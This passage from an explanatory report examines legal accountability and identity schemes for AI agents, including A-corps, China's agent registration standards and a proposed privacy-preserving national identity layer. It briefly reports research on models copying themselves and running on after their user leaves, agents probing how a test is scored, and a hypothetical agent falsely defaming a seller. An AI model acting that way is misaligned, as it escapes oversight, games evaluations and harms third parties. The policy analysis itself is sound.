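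Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, write that every legal system that has ruled on the question classifies AI systems as objects. An A-corp would not have to change that, because the company, not the AI, would be the legal person. But A-corps would need legislation, and a country that allowed them could not force other countries to recognise them. A New York court will usually accept that a foreign company exists, but it might hesitate if the company had no human managers.

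The proposal is strongest on compensation, because a claimant could sue an entity with its own property, provided the owner had put enough into it. The argument from incentives is more speculative because it requires AIs to care about keeping an A-corp's resources, whereas METR thought the agents at Hugging Face were mainly trying to learn how a test was scored. An owner could also hide behind a nominee, as the owners of ordinary companies sometimes do.

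Some agents might have no current owner. Blycha and colleagues cite research that Anthropic published in October 2026 on whether models could copy themselves without access to a data centre. If an agent did that and kept running after its user closed the account, its original credential would at best identify the person who started it.

### What China has adopted

China has gone further than most countries towards official identities for agents. On 8 May 2026, three national authorities issued a policy on agents. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the state is to "explore" registration platforms that would manage agents' digital identities and hold information about their developers. The policy does not require anyone to register.

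Seven national standards followed in June (Cao, 2026, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, South China Morning Post). Under the identity part, described in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026), a registration provider verifies an agent, opens an account for it, assigns it a unique code and issues credentials. The provider can later suspend, reactivate or revoke them. Agents must authenticate each other before they interact.

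The standards are guidance. The state broadcaster CCTV reported in *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026) that the first round of registration in July gave codes to more than 2,000 agents in key industries.

### The proposed national identity layer

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, July 2026) presents a more ambitious system. State bodies had built it and were testing it internally, with a public launch planned for the third quarter of 2026, so the paper describes a design and has no figures on use. Most of its authors work for the institutions involved, and the lead author runs a company with a share in the joint venture that operates the platform.

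The system is meant to link every participating agent to a verified person without revealing that person's identity to websites. It does this by dividing the information among government bodies.

| Body | What it holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | The person's identity and a reference number | The person's agents |
| State Information Center | The reference number and the agents linked to it | The person's identity |
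| China Internet Network Information Center | The agent's public address and key | Both halves of the link to the person |
| Website | Proof that a verified person stands behind the agent | The person's identity and the reference number |

To register an agent, its owner uses the State Information Center's application to reach the police ministry's identity service, which checks the owner's face and returns only a reference number. Rules that took effect in July 2025 already give that service a legal basis. The owner then installs the Center's software wherever the agent runs, and the Center issues a credential for the agent's key. Owners go through the identity check once, but they have to link each new agent unless it is a sub-agent using the same software.

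Whenever the agent calls a website that requires accountability, it produces a fresh proof from its credential. The website stores the proof, which connects the call to the agent. If the agent is later suspected of fraud, tracing its owner takes two steps:

1. A legal authority makes the State Information Center hand over the reference number for that agent.
2. The authority makes the Ministry of Public Security say whose number it is.

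Only the legal authority ever sees both an agent's identity and its owner's. A hacker who broke into one of the two databases would get a list of people or a list of agents, but not which person owns which agent. Someone cheated by an agent could not identify its owner either, and would have to persuade the authorities to start a trace.

He and colleagues acknowledge that the weakness of this arrangement is that both bodies belong to one state. The state can lawfully compel both, and no technical barrier stops an improper request. The system does not notify the person being traced. Each body can log its own step, but no overseer can currently combine the logs to see the whole trace. He and colleagues accept that a cryptographic design that required several parties to use their keys together would resist abuse better, but they did not choose it because it would have meant rebuilding the national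 identity service.

The design therefore offers real protection from companies but very little from the state. The paper describes it as suitable only where courts credibly restrain whoever does the tracing, and takes no position on whether China meets that condition. That is the most important question about the system, but people who help to run it wrote the paper, and they were perhaps never likely to answer it.

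According to the paper, no Chinese law required anyone to link an agent through this system as of July 2026. Pressure to link one would come from websites that refused agents without a credential. If registration became compulsory, the paper says, its assessment of whether the design was appropriate would have to start again.

### Recognition in other countries

He et al. do not expect other countries to recognise these identities automatically. They write that a Chinese agent identity is not valid under the European rules, just as a Chinese identity card is not valid as a travel document. The system depends on Chinese institutions. To recognise the identities, other countries would need agreements with China or a separate mechanism, and neither exists for agents.

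They also expect a country where courts restrain the state to refuse tracing requests from one where they do not, unless the request goes through equivalent safeguards at home. If so, agents from the two kinds of country will have trouble dealing with each other, and the market for their services will split.

This is plausible, but it combines two decisions that a country could make separately: whether to trust another country's identity checks, and whether to set up a quick procedure with that country for tracing people. A New York shop might accept a Chinese credential as proof that a real person stands behind an agent. That would not help the shop learn the person's name, because an American court cannot order the State Information Center to disclose anything.

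Recognizing identities across borders is easier for people than for agents. EU law requires member states to accept one another's approved electronic identities for many public services. In 2022 UNCITRAL adopted a model law that gives an identity check abroad the same legal effect as a local one if it is equally reliable. The model law has force only in countries that enact it, and it doesn't cover who is responsible for an agent. It could still be a useful starting point, since the link between an agent and a person most needs recognition.

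### Theft, sub-agents and privacy

Each design is weak somewhere.

| Problem | Instance identifier | Signed delegation | A-corp | China's identity layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen or false credential | Anyone can copy an unsigned number | A thief with the private key can act until somebody revokes it or it expires | A nominee can pose as the owner | A stand-in can pass the face check |
| Sub-agents | Each needs its own number | Each can receive a narrower permission | All act for one company | Some share a key, so a trace finds only the group |
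| Privacy | Depends on what the deployer publishes | The user can reveal selected details | The owner has to be on record | Hides the owner from websites, not from the state |
| Owner in an uncooperative country | May name a contact abroad | May name a user whom no court can reach | May have property within reach | A foreign court depends on Chinese authorities |

Theft is partly a technical problem, and short expiry times reduce the damage. False owners are harder to deal with. He and colleagues expect a black market in verified people, because every system of real-name registration has produced one. Somebody could pay a student to complete the face check once, then link any number of agents to that student. A trace would correctly identify the student, who would have no money and not know what the agents were doing.

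Whether a shared credential identifies everyone behind a sub-agent depends on who supplied it. If Inês's agent starts a helper on the same servers, a key shared by both agents still identifies her. If it hires a negotiating agent from a company in Madrid, the company is also a principal, and a single credential in Inês's name would hide its involvement. Each agent should therefore have its own credential, with a reference to the one that authorised it. An agent should not be able to grant broader permissions than it has, so one allowed to spend €600 could not authorise a helper to spend €1,000.

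Records that help a court can also help someone profile an agent's owner. In the Chinese design, an agent shows the same public address everywhere, so websites that pool their records can follow it from site to site. The system would not give them the owner's name, but an agent that books one household's medical appointments reveals which household it serves. The State Information Center can also see that several agents belong to one unnamed person.

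The European wallet has a different flaw, according to He and colleagues. Under EU law, the issuer needs permission to track what people do with their wallets. But each credential carries the same signature every time a person shows it, so an issuer that obtained a website's records could recognise the signature. The authors are defending a rival approach, but their technical point does not depend on it. Using a different reference number for each shop and a fresh credential for each run would make it harder to track Inês's agent in this way.

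### How many agents identify themselves

Nobody appears to have published a reliable count of deployed agents, or of how many identify themselves. The closest is *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, in which Leon Staufer and colleagues examined 30 prominent agents and found that most do not disclose by default that they are AI. Their figure counts products, and a single popular product could account for more activity than the other 29 combined.

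The 2,000 codes in China are registrations, and there is no total to compare them with. Kurtz and Krawiecka cite an estimate that machine identities outnumber human ones in businesses by more than 80 to one, but this includes service accounts and access keys for ordinary software. He and colleagues have promised to publish figures on agents and traces after their launch, possibly only as ranges, because some of the data belong to the government.

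Low adoption is a serious problem for all these schemes because the people whose agents a court most needs to trace have the most reason to keep them anonymous. Lawful companies may also refuse to take part, as Perplexity did when it declined to identify its Assistant to Amazon. A website can turn away agents without credentials only if it can recognise them as agents. An agent that works through a person's own browser can look much like the person, so to be certain, a website would have to demand identification from human visitors too. That would be excessive for ordinary shopping or reading, but reasonable for opening a bank account.

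Governments could require the companies that run agents to verify their customers' identities. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies do this for their foreign customers. A similar rule for agent companies would cover an agent on servers in Virginia, whether or not it showed websites a credential, but not one running on a laptop in Lisbon.

### When the owner is out of reach

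A claimant who uses a credential to identify the person behind an agent may still be unable to collect from that person, as regulators found with Clearview. If an agent's owner has no property in New York and lives in a country that does not enforce American judgments, a shop in New York gains little from knowing exactly who the owner is.

The shop could protect itself by asking for a deposit or for a guarantee from an insurer in the United States, and the credential could name the insurer. This would suit large transactions. For a €600 camera, it is simpler to take payment before sending the goods.

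Courts can sometimes proceed against property when they cannot reach its owner. Alexander and colleagues give the example of *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), which was formally a case against the wine. The court in such a case decides who is entitled to the casks, without treating them as persons, and its ruling binds everybody with an interest in them. American law now allows similar cases against internet domain names that infringe a trade mark. If legislation allowed it, a court might deal in the same way with money that an unidentified agent had left in a New York account. The method only works for property within the court's territory, and an agent can move money out before a judge can freeze it.

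Revoking a credential may be more effective, because it requires the issuer's cooperation rather than the owner's. In the Chinese system, revocation takes effect the next time a website checks the agent's proof. An American court could similarly order the California company to stop Inês's agent. But officials could do great harm if they misused the power to cut off all of a person's agents. He and colleagues say that only authorised government agencies may request such a cutoff in China, and that it is not yet settled which agencies qualify or how a person could appeal.

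### Whether a declared jurisdiction should bind others

Inês declares Portugal in the last field of her credential, and it is fair to hold her to that. If she gives a Lisbon address for court papers, she should not be able to complain that the shop used it. If she accepts the Portuguese courts, she should not later deny that they can hear the case.

It is less clear that the shop should be bound. Under Brussels I Recast, a choice of court requires an agreement between the parties. The shop's computer might be able to make such an agreement, since contracts between automated systems can be valid, but only if the shop had set it up to accept such terms. The shop's conditions probably specify New York. The two machines would then have exchanged contradictory statements that neither Inês nor the shop's staff had read, and a court would have to apply the ordinary rules, including those that protect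 consumers.

The choice of law in an agent's credential should not bind people outside the transaction at all. Suppose the agent, while negotiating, falsely tells the shop that a seller in Madrid deals in stolen cameras. The Madrid seller never saw the credential. Rome II excludes defamation, but its general rule on choosing a law for civil wrongs supports this limit, because the choice may not "prejudice the rights of third parties". Similarly, a company can choose Delaware law for its internal affairs by incorporating there, but it cannot insist on Delaware's injury law after its lorry hits somebody in Ohio.

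The declaration also could not limit a regulator. The GDPR and the AI Act define their own territorial scope, and an American company could not escape either by writing "Virginia" in the declaration. Blycha and colleagues propose a more elaborate system in which each registered agent carries a "legal context clause" that applies the relevant legislation and court decisions as the agent acts. Such a clause could help an agent follow the law, but somebody would first have to decide which country's law was relevant to each act.

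The declaration is more useful as a minimum promise. Inês would agree that people can always sue her in Portugal, and they would keep any right to sue elsewhere. Legislators could also require the declared place to be one where the principal lives, has a business or has insurance. Otherwise, principals would have an incentive to pick a country with weak laws and slow courts, as some shipowners register ships wherever the rules are lightest.
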